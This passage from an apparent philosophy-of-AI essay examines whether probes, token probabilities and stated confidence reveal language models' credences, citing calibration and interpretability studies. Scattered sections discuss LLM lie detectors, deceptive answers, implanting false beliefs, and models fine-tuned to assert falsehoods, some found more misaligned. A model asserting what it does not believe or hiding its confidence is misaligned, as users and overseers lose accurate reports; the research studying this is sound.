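The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to rule this out.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
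| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model is undecided about a question, with a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Reporting this honestly gives a loss of 0.25, while reporting certainty in one answer gives a loss of 0. Even reporting 0.4 for each answer, which doesn't add up to 1, gives a lower loss than the honest report. Under the Brier score, the honest report has a lower loss than certainty. For a statement that is true half the time, the average loss is 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.5 for reporting 1.

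Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that, partway through training, returns 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation. Changing these outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 would lower the loss, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The CCS loss is therefore not a strictly proper scoring rule, and they conclude that the probe is at best a guide to what the model believes outright. Replacing the loss with a strictly proper rule would require the statements' truth values, which CCS was designed to work without.

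Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, read the two terms as measures of incoherence and indecisiveness. They propose extending the incoherence measure to larger sets of related statements, so that the outputs would have to be consistent under "and" and "or" as well as "not". They also say that a 50% probability of heads would be a perfectly coherent belief if all the probes agreed on it, but their proposals keep a term for indecisiveness, which penalizes that output.

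CCS can still return a middling value despite the pressure towards certainty. One set of weights has to serve all the questions, and the final output is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. If the two texts for a question get the same score, this average is 0.5 however large the weights are. Still, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found that the extremeness of the outputs can be a very poor guide to their reliability. They applied CCS separately to the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose encoder reads the question and whose decoder writes the answer. The outputs were far more extreme on the encoder, where accuracy was 52.3%, than on the decoder, where it was 97.8%.

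Fry and colleagues explain why accuracy and confidence can differ like this. Whether the averaged output is above or below 0.5 depends only on which of the two texts gets the higher score, and multiplying or dividing both scores by 10 doesn't change which is higher. They recommend that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "Yes", since 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set.

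### The order of the scores and their scale

To separate true statements from false ones, a probe relies on what the language model has learned as well as on the fitting. Bao and colleagues fitted logistic, SVM, mass-mean and neural-network probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements about animals. On the test statements, all four ranked every true statement above every false one. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers and fitted the probes again, the rankings were close to chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect.

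A perfect ranking stays perfect if every score is multiplied by 10, or cubed. Accuracy is almost as insensitive to such changes, because it depends only on which side of the boundary a statement falls. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared the same four kinds of probe by accuracy and found logistic regression and linear SVMs the best. Multiplying the SVM's scores by 100 would not change that result. If one statement gets 0.9 and another 0.6, the order may reflect a difference inside the model, but the fitting procedure determines the size of the gap.

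## The observer's estimate and the model's own credence

Suppose a researcher has sorted out the scale. She has fitted a truth probe, rescaled its outputs on held-out statements and checked the result, and of the statements that score 0.7, 70% are true. It is tempting to conclude that the scores are now the model's credences. Calibration doesn't support that conclusion, for these reasons:

1. A calibrated truth probe estimates how often statements that leave the model in a given state are true.
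2. That estimate draws on labels that the model never had.
3. The model's credence in a statement can differ from the estimate.
4. So calibration alone doesn't make the score the model's credence.

The first premise mostly restates the definition of calibration. Anyone who could see the activations and had a record of which earlier statements were true should assign a new statement roughly this probability, so the probability is an observer's estimate.

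The second premise is about who has the record of past answers. A quizmaster who has heard a contestant answer hundreds of questions may notice that when she answers a geography question instantly, she is right one time in five. The next time she does it, he should put the chance that she is right at 0.2. He can do this only because he has watched her. She hasn't kept track of her results, and she may be almost certain of her answer.

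The third premise only requires that a model can be overconfident or underconfident. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. They use one symbol for the real probability that a patient with certain symptoms has a disease and another for the probability the model assigns, and they don't assume that the two are equal.

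The observer's estimate and the model's own credence are sometimes equal. If a model is well calibrated and its credences already take account of everything in the activation that bears on the truth, an observer can't improve on them, so the best possible probe returns the model's credence. This is probably close to what happens for "Paris is in France". A probe's success on easy facts is therefore compatible with reading its score as either quantity, and only the model's mistakes can distinguish the two readings.

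### One hundred misconceptions

Suppose 20 of 100 claims in a book of popular misconceptions are in fact true. A model affirms all 100 and acts on every one. Suppose also that it bets to win money. For each claim, it accepts a bet that wins £1 if the claim is true and loses £15 if it is false, but declines if the possible loss is £25. An agent with a credence of 0.95 in each claim would do the same, because it would value the first bet at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = +£0.20 and the second at −£0.30. An agent with a credence of 0.20 would value the first bet at −£11.80.

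Now suppose the activations partly indicate what kind of claim this is, perhaps because it sounds like folk wisdom, and that 20% of such claims in the probe's training data were true. The probe returns 0.20 for each of the 100 claims. Twenty of them are true, so the probe is perfectly calibrated, but its output differs from the model's credence by 0.75 every time.

Fitting would favour this probe. On the 100 claims, a score of 0.20 has an average Brier penalty of 0.16 and an average log loss of 0.50, while a score of 0.95 has an average Brier penalty of 0.72 and an average log loss of 2.41.

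Conversely, a probe that faithfully reported an overconfident model's credences would appear miscalibrated. Suppose the test set also contains 900 ordinary claims in which the model has the same credence of 0.95, and 873 of them are true. The faithful probe returns 0.95 for all 1,000 claims, of which 893 are true. Recalibration lowers its output to 0.893, which makes it calibrated over the whole set. A second probe that distinguishes the two groups, returning 0.20 for the misconceptions and 0.97 for the rest, is also calibrated. For each misconception, two perfectly calibrated probes therefore return 0.893 and 0.20, although the model's credence is 0.95.

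The model bets on the misconceptions exactly as it bets on ordinary facts, so the fact that an observer can identify them from its activations doesn't show that the model doubts them at some level. It has information that would justify doubt, much as the contestant's speed would justify doubt in anyone who had kept score, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it does doubt them. For an interpretationist, that is enough to conclude that the model has no such doubt. On a representational account, it also matters whether the trace of folk wisdom affects anything the model does, and in the example it doesn't.

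*The Confidence Manifold* also reports results for CCS, which uses no truth labels, on the misconception questions in *TruthfulQA*. CCS scored 0.54 to 0.85, while the supervised probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. This gap is consistent with some of the supervised probes' advantage coming from the labels, but CCS has enough other weaknesses that the comparison is only suggestive.

A probe may also fail to recognize the class. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, their correctness probe returned 0.67, and they concluded that it doesn't detect confident misconceptions. However, selecting answers already known to be wrong makes any probe's scores look too high. If a perfectly calibrated probe gives 0.67 to each of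 300 answers, about 99 of them will be wrong, all with a score of 0.67.

### What researchers say about their own probes

Bao and colleagues say that a probe fitted on labelled statements can detect whether the language model believes a new statement. Others are more careful. Yamin and colleagues, who test models' stated probabilities against their decisions, say that supervised labels add "external information" to a probe, which complicates reading its outputs as the model's beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* calls its calibrated scores "representation-based estimates of epistemic support". This wording suits the misconceptions example because the activations there give each claim only weak support, whatever the model's credence in it.

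*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* makes the complaint about labels more sharply. People can check on a map that the city of Bissau is not in Congo, but they don't know how the model would label that claim, or whether it encountered Bissau in training. A probe fitted to labels based on the map reflects "our labeling choices". The paper also objects that a score of 0.5 from an uncalibrated probe might mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't discriminate. It proposes, among other things, calibrated outputs, which readers could interpret as the model's degree of support for a statement.

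The remedy, conformal prediction, doesn't answer the first complaint, because its calibration uses the same kind of label. It returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The correct label depends on Bissau's actual location, even if the model firmly places Bissau in Congo. The paper does better with its third class of statements, which are neither true nor false because they concern invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The paper bases those labels on a judgement about what the model could have learned.

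Xi and colleagues use a probe to teach a model to state its confidence. They argue that the training label must come from the model's own knowledge, not an external judge's opinion, and that the probe score qualifies because it reads what the model's hidden state encodes. But they fitted the probe to right-or-wrong grades that another model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, had given the answers, so the label still depends indirectly on an external judge.

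In one of their examples, the model answered York, with 85% confidence, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe returned 0.665, so the researchers replaced 85 with 66 in the training text. The new number may be closer to the model's own credence, or it may be a better estimate of how often answers of that kind are correct. Good calibration supports only the second interpretation.

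### Labels as a means of finding the signal

Defenders of probes can reply that the labels only help to find a signal the model has already learned, since a truth probe fitted on a model with random weights is nearly useless. The training statements are mostly facts that the model gets right, so the labels also match its beliefs in most cases. Once the probe has found the right direction, it should track the model's beliefs about new claims, including those the model is wrong about.

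Some evidence favours this reply. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models, by prompting or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and applied truth probes fitted on general knowledge. In the probes' outputs, the implanted claims came to resemble known truths more than known falsehoods. The probes' training labels did not cover these claims, and the outputs followed the change in the model. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to a model's own answers. The outputs helped predict whether the model would retract an answer, and the paper suggests that such probes may capture the model's belief rather than truth as such. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answers in a conversation, froze it, and tracked its output after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output moved with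 the answer that the model kept.

A probe can also track something in a model that the model's answers don't reveal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to assert false facts. The researchers subtracted the average probe score for the false version of a fact from the average for the true version, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. They call the result surviving belief in the true fact. Every model asserted the false version, but those with a larger surviving belief tended to be more misaligned. This is a correlation, and a surviving belief of two standard deviations doesn't translate into any particular credence. Still, the correlation would be hard to explain if the probe read only what the model was about to say.

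So the reply is at least partly right. But the more fully it is right, the less its defenders can rely on calibration. If labels merely locate the model's own signal, the probe should score the 100 misconceptions at 0.95 and so be badly miscalibrated on them. Good calibration there would count against the reply. Defenders can cite a probe's errors where the model also errs, as *Believe It or Not* does in effect, but they can't cite the probe's agreement with the facts.

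The training data may also leave it unclear which signal a probe has learned. When a model knows the answer to a question and gives it truthfully, its belief and its output both match the correct answer, so a probe could fit any of the three equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends including cases in which the model answers deceptively, which separates the output from the correct answer. But a deceptive model usually still believes the correct answer, so separating belief from the correct answer requires cases in which the model is honestly mistaken.

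Researchers often leave out these cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which the researchers check by sampling five answers to each question. This definition is based on the model, but they then discard every question on which the assistant disagrees with the facts, because they want to know whether lie detectors can recover knowledge the model has. That is sensible for their purpose, but on the remaining questions a detector of truth and a detector of belief would score the same.

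*Believe It or Not* also has a stricter test, in which the researchers label the implanted claims false and look for a single direction that separates both these claims and ordinary falsehoods from truths. Any success would show that the model still encodes a difference between implanted claims and true ones, but not that it disbelieves the implanted claims, because the researchers chose the labels to find any such difference.

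### The simplicity of linear probes

Another reply is that a linear probe is too simple to add much of its own. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares decoding to a scavenger hunt. Another person's ability to follow the clues doesn't show that you can, because they may be cleverer than you, but if a child can follow them, you surely can too. Similarly, the language model is much more complex than a small linear probe, so it should be able to extract whatever the probe can extract from an activation.

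That shows that the model could use the information, not that it does. Yetman accepts the difference, and asks for evidence that the state plays a causal role in the model's behaviour before counting it as a representation. The misconceptions example needs only a very simple probe. Suppose an activation has just two relevant features. The first, $a$, is 1 if the model affirms the claim and 0 if it denies it. The second, $m$, is 1 if the claim sounds like folk wisdom and 0 if it doesn't, and the model makes no use of it. Among the training claims that don't sound like folk wisdom, 97% of those the model affirms are true, and 3% of those it denies. Of the folk claims, all of which it affirms, 20% are true. The logistic probe that matches these frequencies has the score

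$$s = -3.48 + 6.95\,a - 4.86\,m$$

For an ordinary claim that the model affirms, $s$ is 3.47 and the output is 0.97. For a misconception, $s$ is −1.39 and the output is 0.20. The difference in $s$ comes from one of the probe's three parameters, which subtracts 4.86 for a feature that the model does not use.

Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Researchers preferred linear classifiers because neurons could plausibly do a similar calculation, whereas a powerful non-linear one might extract information that the brain couldn't use. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are still "informationally greedy" and will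 use any difference between two conditions. For instance, classifiers decode visual motion better from V1, an early visual area, than from V5, which specializes in motion (86% against 65% accuracy in one study). They also don't think it is enough for the decoded information to predict behaviour, since it may only correlate with the information that the brain uses. They see more promise in results that link the layout of the activity to behaviour through a psychological model. In two experiments, people responded faster when their brain activity lay farther from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

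### Fitting a probe to something other than truth

If truth labels are the problem, a researcher can use different ones. The 100 misconceptions show how much the choice matters:

| What the labels record | Labels for the 100 claims | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | 20 true, 80 false | 0.20 |
| Whether the model's own answer is right | 20 right, 80 wrong | 0.20 |
| Whether the model affirms the claim when sampled | 100 affirmed | 1.00 |
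| The credence that explains the model's bets | 0.95 for each | 0.95 |

The truth score and the correctness score are the same only because the model affirms every claim. If it denied a claim, the two scores for that claim would add up to 1. Both scores depend on an answer key, so the argument against reading a calibrated truth probe as a credence applies equally to a correctness probe.

The choice of labels can change the direction that a probe finds, as well as the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to separate false claims that people in a historical figure's era believed from claims that were false even by the standards of that era. Its direction was almost at right angles to their truth probe's. The activations contained information about both what people once believed and what is true, and the labels determined which one the probe picked up.

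Sampling frequencies can be computed without an answer key, but they measure how often a model gives an answer, not how sure it is. Someone who thinks Lyon has a 40% chance of being the answer, and every other city a smaller chance, may say "Lyon" every time. Keeling and Street pointed out that the temperature setting also affects the frequency.

Xi and colleagues compared several of these quantities as targets for teaching Qwen3-14B to state its confidence. On question sets outside the training data, the average calibration error was 0.113 when the target was the probe score, 0.227 when it was the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, and 0.236 when it was the share that agreed with the answer in question. For someone who wants to know when to trust an answer, the probe score is the best of these targets. But the comparison measures how well confidence matches the facts.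 If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, its agreement rate is very badly calibrated but may still be a fair indication of how firmly it holds the answer.

Among the possible targets for a probe, choices come closest to reflecting what a credence is supposed to do. But interpreting them again requires knowing the model's preferences. A probe fitted to bets will also use whatever in the activation predicts them, which could include the size of the stakes or signs of what the user wants to hear. Predicting more bets of the same kind would therefore be weak evidence that the probe measures credence. A more informative test would be to fit the probe on bets and then check whether its score predicts something else that depends on credence, such as whether the model looks a claim up before relying on it.

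## Comparison with token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can get a model's token probability for "Yes", or its stated confidence, without an answer key or an account of the model's preferences. If either number were the model's credence, researchers could check a probe against it and might not need the probe.

### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence from its token probabilities alone. They begin with the probability of "Yes" after the question "Is it the case that $p$?", and find it too low for two reasons. The model might agree in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed". It might also avoid the question, for example by replying that an AI language model can't address such issues. So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of all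 the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and take the ratio

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.06 to other forms of assent, 0.11 to all forms of dissent and 0.23 to everything else. Its credence in $p$ is then 0.66/(0.66 + 0.11), or about 0.86.

Hofweber and colleagues say that this approach captures only "revealed belief", the belief shown in a model's answers, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie. It also assumes that the model has beliefs. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they make its predictions worse. Such a model may therefore have no beliefs. They think training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth part of what the internal states are for.

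They treat the ratio as a credence because a model should be more likely to say yes the surer it is of $p$. That would make the ratio rise with the credence, but it wouldn't make them equal. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in $p$ and its training text answers every question correctly, it minimizes its expected log loss by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, saying "Yes" 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, and saying it every time earns 0.7, so training pushes the probability towards 1. Developers often apply both kinds of training to the same model, so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 may have a credence of 0.7.

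### From tokens to propositions

Keeling and Street raise a more basic objection. Token probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions, so inferring credences from token probabilities requires a bridging principle. They reject using the probability of "Yes" or the total probability of assent, for much the same reasons as Hofweber and colleagues. They also reject the ratio of the probability of assent to the combined probability of assent and dissent.

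The ratio leaves out irrelevant words like "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose a model gives 0.02 to "Yes", 0.001 to "No" and 0.9 to "Probably". The ratio is 0.95, although the model will usually answer "Probably". Including "probably" raises a new problem, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

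Hofweber and colleagues exclude such expressions on purpose, because they want to test whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high, as a rational speaker would. If the expressions helped to define the credence, the test would be partly circular. This is a good reason, but the ratio is still a poor measure of credence in the "Probably" case, where the exclusion removes almost everything the model was likely to say.

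Models can also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, as with "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" A principle that uses only one wording is arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings would make the number more stable, but Keeling and Street think someone would still have to explain why the average should track the credence.

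These objections are strong against defining credence as a token probability but weaker against using token probabilities as evidence of credence. A thermometer gives different readings in the mouth and the armpit, but both are evidence about a fever. The same applies to probe scores, which also need a principle connecting them to the proposition.

Stated confidence is easier to interpret as a degree of belief than token probabilities are, because "75%" in reply to "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" is already about the proposition. But the number is sampled from the model's token probabilities, so the same model may write 75 on one run and 90 on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. They find it plausible that a hundred reports could, if most of them fell between 93% and 97%, but they note that nobody has proposed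 a mechanism by which the credence would affect the reports.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), the first careful comparison of probes with token probabilities, tested two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used yes-no questions from web searches, science exam questions, and true and false assertions written by crowdworkers. On the search questions, GPT-J's probe was right 62.5% of the time, and its token probabilities favoured the right answer 61.8% of the time. The corresponding figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on the science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on the assertions.

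Some researchers had described such gaps as lying. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In confabulation, the model's probabilities are confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. The quotation marks are theirs, and they make no claim about any intention to deceive.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the token probabilities on others.

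"Deception" was common only on the crowdworkers' assertions, where the probe also made many errors. Elsewhere, most disagreements arose when either the probe or the model's output was uncertain. The probe's outputs also matched observed frequencies much better than the model's output probabilities did, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's success to this better calibration on uncertain answers.

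A weighted average of the probe's output and the token probability beat the probe alone in four of six cases, reaching 90.5% for GPT-J on the science questions. GPT-J computes its answer from the same final activation that the probe took as input, so that activation must contain useful information that the probe didn't extract. Liu and colleagues infer that the model encodes some of the information non-linearly.

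The probe also had an unfair advantage because it was trained on thousands of labelled questions, while the model answered without fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the assertions, but still trailed it by 1.7 points on the search questions.

### A bias towards one answer

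A model that gives the same answer every time will score about 50% on a balanced set of true-or-false assertions, however much it knows, so an accuracy of 50.4% does not necessarily indicate ignorance. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It followed in half the cases, but the model answered "YES" every time.

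A linear probe on the model's activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC (or AUROC) of 0.964. This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. But the model's output also contained most of this information. The margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" before it converts them to probabilities, had an AUC of 0.887. All the margins were too high, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which "YES" and "NO" are equally likely. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

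The margin is the log-odds of "YES" against "NO", so the logistic function converts it into Hofweber and colleagues' ratio if "YES" and "NO" are the only answers counted. A margin of 2.93 becomes a ratio of 0.95. On their account, the model would have a credence above 0.5 in every conclusion, and a credence of 0.95 in a conclusion that it is equally likely to have ranked among the valid ones or the invalid ones.

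The model's excess log-odds for "YES" seem to come from the word itself and not from any belief about the conclusions. The researchers tried a negated version of the question, which reverses every right answer. A model that thought nearly all the conclusions valid should have switched to "NO", but this one still mostly answered "YES". Without that test, someone could defend the numbers as real credences. A model that believed 19 out of 20 candidate conclusions to be valid would have log-odds about 2.9 higher than one that believed half of them were. Four worked examples also brought the average margin down almost exactly to zero and largely preserved the order of the conclusions, as a corrected belief about the base rate would.

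Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. This somewhat weakens Keeling and Street's point about wording. If rewording a question mainly adds a constant to every log-odds, the propositions stay in the same order, and a researcher can estimate the constant and subtract it. With arbitrary answer letters, however, the order could also be wrong. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, its AUC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, meaning it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones.

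The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. In these two models, the token probabilities contained almost all the information about validity that the probe could extract. The problems are synthetic and none of the models is large, so the result may not carry over to ordinary facts. Some of the signal was unrelated to logic. A probe on activations for the conclusion alone, with no premises, had an AUC of 0.817 because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves.

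### The same ranking with different numbers

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a correctness probe with the probabilities stated by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states how likely the answer is to be right. The probe predicts from the model's activations whether the answer will turn out correct.

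On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe and the model's stated probability ranked right answers above wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were too high in the upper half of the scale. When the model stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time.

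This pattern is expected if the probe's advantage comes from its labels. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could improve the calibration without looking inside the model, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. Sarfati and colleagues' experiments in mathematics support this. When they applied this kind of correction to the numbers stated by a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the error was 0.125, slightly below the probe's 0.143.

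Relabelling the scale can't improve a ranking, however, and the probe ranked better than the stated probability in other models. The probe's AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability, and the advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar check. The activations of GLM-4.5-Air evidently contain information about its chances of being right that its stated probability doesn't reflect.

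Two measures can have equal AUROCs and still disagree on individual cases. Sarfati and colleagues provide better evidence that stated probabilities and probe outputs are connected. They made 1,792 changes to prompts, either removing news articles or inserting misleading ones, and compared the shift in the stated probability with the shift in a similar probe's output. The two shifted in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability without noticeably changing the written reasoning, so the stated probability reflected the removal more faithfully than the reasoning did. The probe's output still shifted in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases.

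### Where stated confidence comes from

If a probe and a stated number rank answers differently, they may draw on different information inside the model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a difference in several open models, including Qwen2.5-7B. They had the model answer each question 50 times and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's output correlated with the model's empirical accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

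The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between their weights (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Perpendicular weights alone don't show that the probes use different information. If two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights and identical outputs. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, and removed one set at a time. They kept 96% to 99% of their original success in predicting stated confidence after removing the accuracy directions, and 72% to 96% of their success in predicting accuracy after removing the confidence directions. The two predictions therefore seem to rely on largely separate information.

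The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions turned negative when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between group averages, such as the average activation before high ratings minus the average before low ones. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate itself and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for both tasks seems to have been enough to reverse the relation.

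Miao and Ungar conclude that models know how likely they are to be right but fail to say so. Their evidence for the failure is stronger than their evidence for the knowledge, because they fitted the accuracy probe to graded answers, and its output may be only an observer's estimate rather than the model's own. They steer the model's stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, which cut the calibration error of Mistral-7B from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. This doesn't show that the model knew the estimate, because the researchers supplied the link between the estimate and the stated confidence, and steering along the confidence direction can produce other numbers just as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18% to 86% depending on the steering strength.

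In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations that stated confidence depends on. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence. If the model worked out a rating only on request, the activation at the line break after the answer shouldn't affect the rating, because it can't reflect a request that comes later in the text. The researchers replaced this activation after a high-confidence answer with the one from a low-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had no such effect.

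They also stopped the position where the model states its confidence from attending to selected earlier positions. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%, at least with a short prompt that left few other routes for the information. Gemma therefore seems to rate an answer as it finishes it, store the rating and retrieve it when asked. Sarfati and colleagues also found evidence that stated confidence forms early. Their larger forecaster stated nearly the same confidence for a question whether or not it had reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set.

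The stored rating is not a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the activation that produces the first word of the answer did not change the rating. This is part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. On a representational account, the stored state is also a serious candidate for a credence, because changing it changes the model's stated confidence. But the experiments so far connect it only with ratings, and a state that affected nothing else would fall well short of the role that credences play.

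### Three readings of a disagreement

For the wrong answer "York" in Xi and colleagues' experiment, the model stated 85% confidence and the probe returned 0.665. One explanation is that the model's credence was about two-thirds, and something inflated the figure before the model stated it. Another is that the credence was 85%, and the probe's output reflected how often answers of this kind are right, which is about two-thirds of the time. Or the model may have had no single credence in York, only several internal states that affect different outputs.

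Distortion of the first kind certainly occurs. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to a question and mostly to its negation too, and four examples were enough to reveal a ranking that its answers had hidden. The ranking was already in the model's output probabilities, so the model's own computation had used the information. Miao and Ungar have no comparable result for their accuracy direction. Their probe can read it, but the model's stated confidence seems to depend on it very little. If the model never uses a number, that number is a poor candidate for its degree of belief.

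The second explanation fits Eternis-Forecaster 8B better. Its probe had no advantage in ranking, and its advantage in calibration is the kind that outcome labels provide. Better ranking, as in GLM-4.5-Air, wouldn't rule this explanation out, since an observer may notice warning signs that the forecaster ignores. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also gives some independent support for stated numbers. The best models' stated confidence had nearly as much predictive power as the beliefs inferred from their responses.

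The best evidence for the third explanation is that the two measures are only weakly related. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, and the average log probability of the answer's tokens did so with 0.75, yet token probabilities explained only a tenth of the variation in stated confidence. But two noisy measures of a single credence could produce the same result. If each correlated with the credence at 0.57 and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32, which is what Kumaran and colleagues found. Their interventions are harder to reconcile with a single credence, because they changed the state that produces the answer without changing the stated confidence. Even so, the answer and the stated confidence could both depend on an earlier state in the computation.

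More evidence about the York answer could favour one explanation over another. If rewording the request, or adding worked examples on unrelated subjects, brought the stated figure down to about two-thirds, the first explanation would gain support, because neither change would give the model new information about York. If the stated figure stayed at 85% under every wording, and the model accepted bets at matching odds and didn't look up the answer when it could, the second would be more likely. If the model still gave 85% but bet as though the chance were two-thirds, neither number would be its credence for all purposes.

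## Whether position along the truth direction measures degree of confidence

The probe's output of 0.665 shows that the model was about two-thirds sure of York only if middling scores go with middling confidence. This assumes that the further a statement lies along the truth direction, the more confident the model is that it is true, and that the model confidently rejects statements far in the opposite direction.

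### Order, distances and a fixed conversion

The hypothesis comes in three strengths. Write $s$ for a statement's score and $c$ for the model's credence in it.

1. The order is meaningful. If one statement scores higher than another, the model is surer of it.
2. The distances are meaningful. Equal steps in score are equal steps in the log-odds of the credence, so that $\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = as + b$ for some constants $a > 0$ and $b$.
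3. One conversion holds everywhere. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for every subject, wording and prompt.

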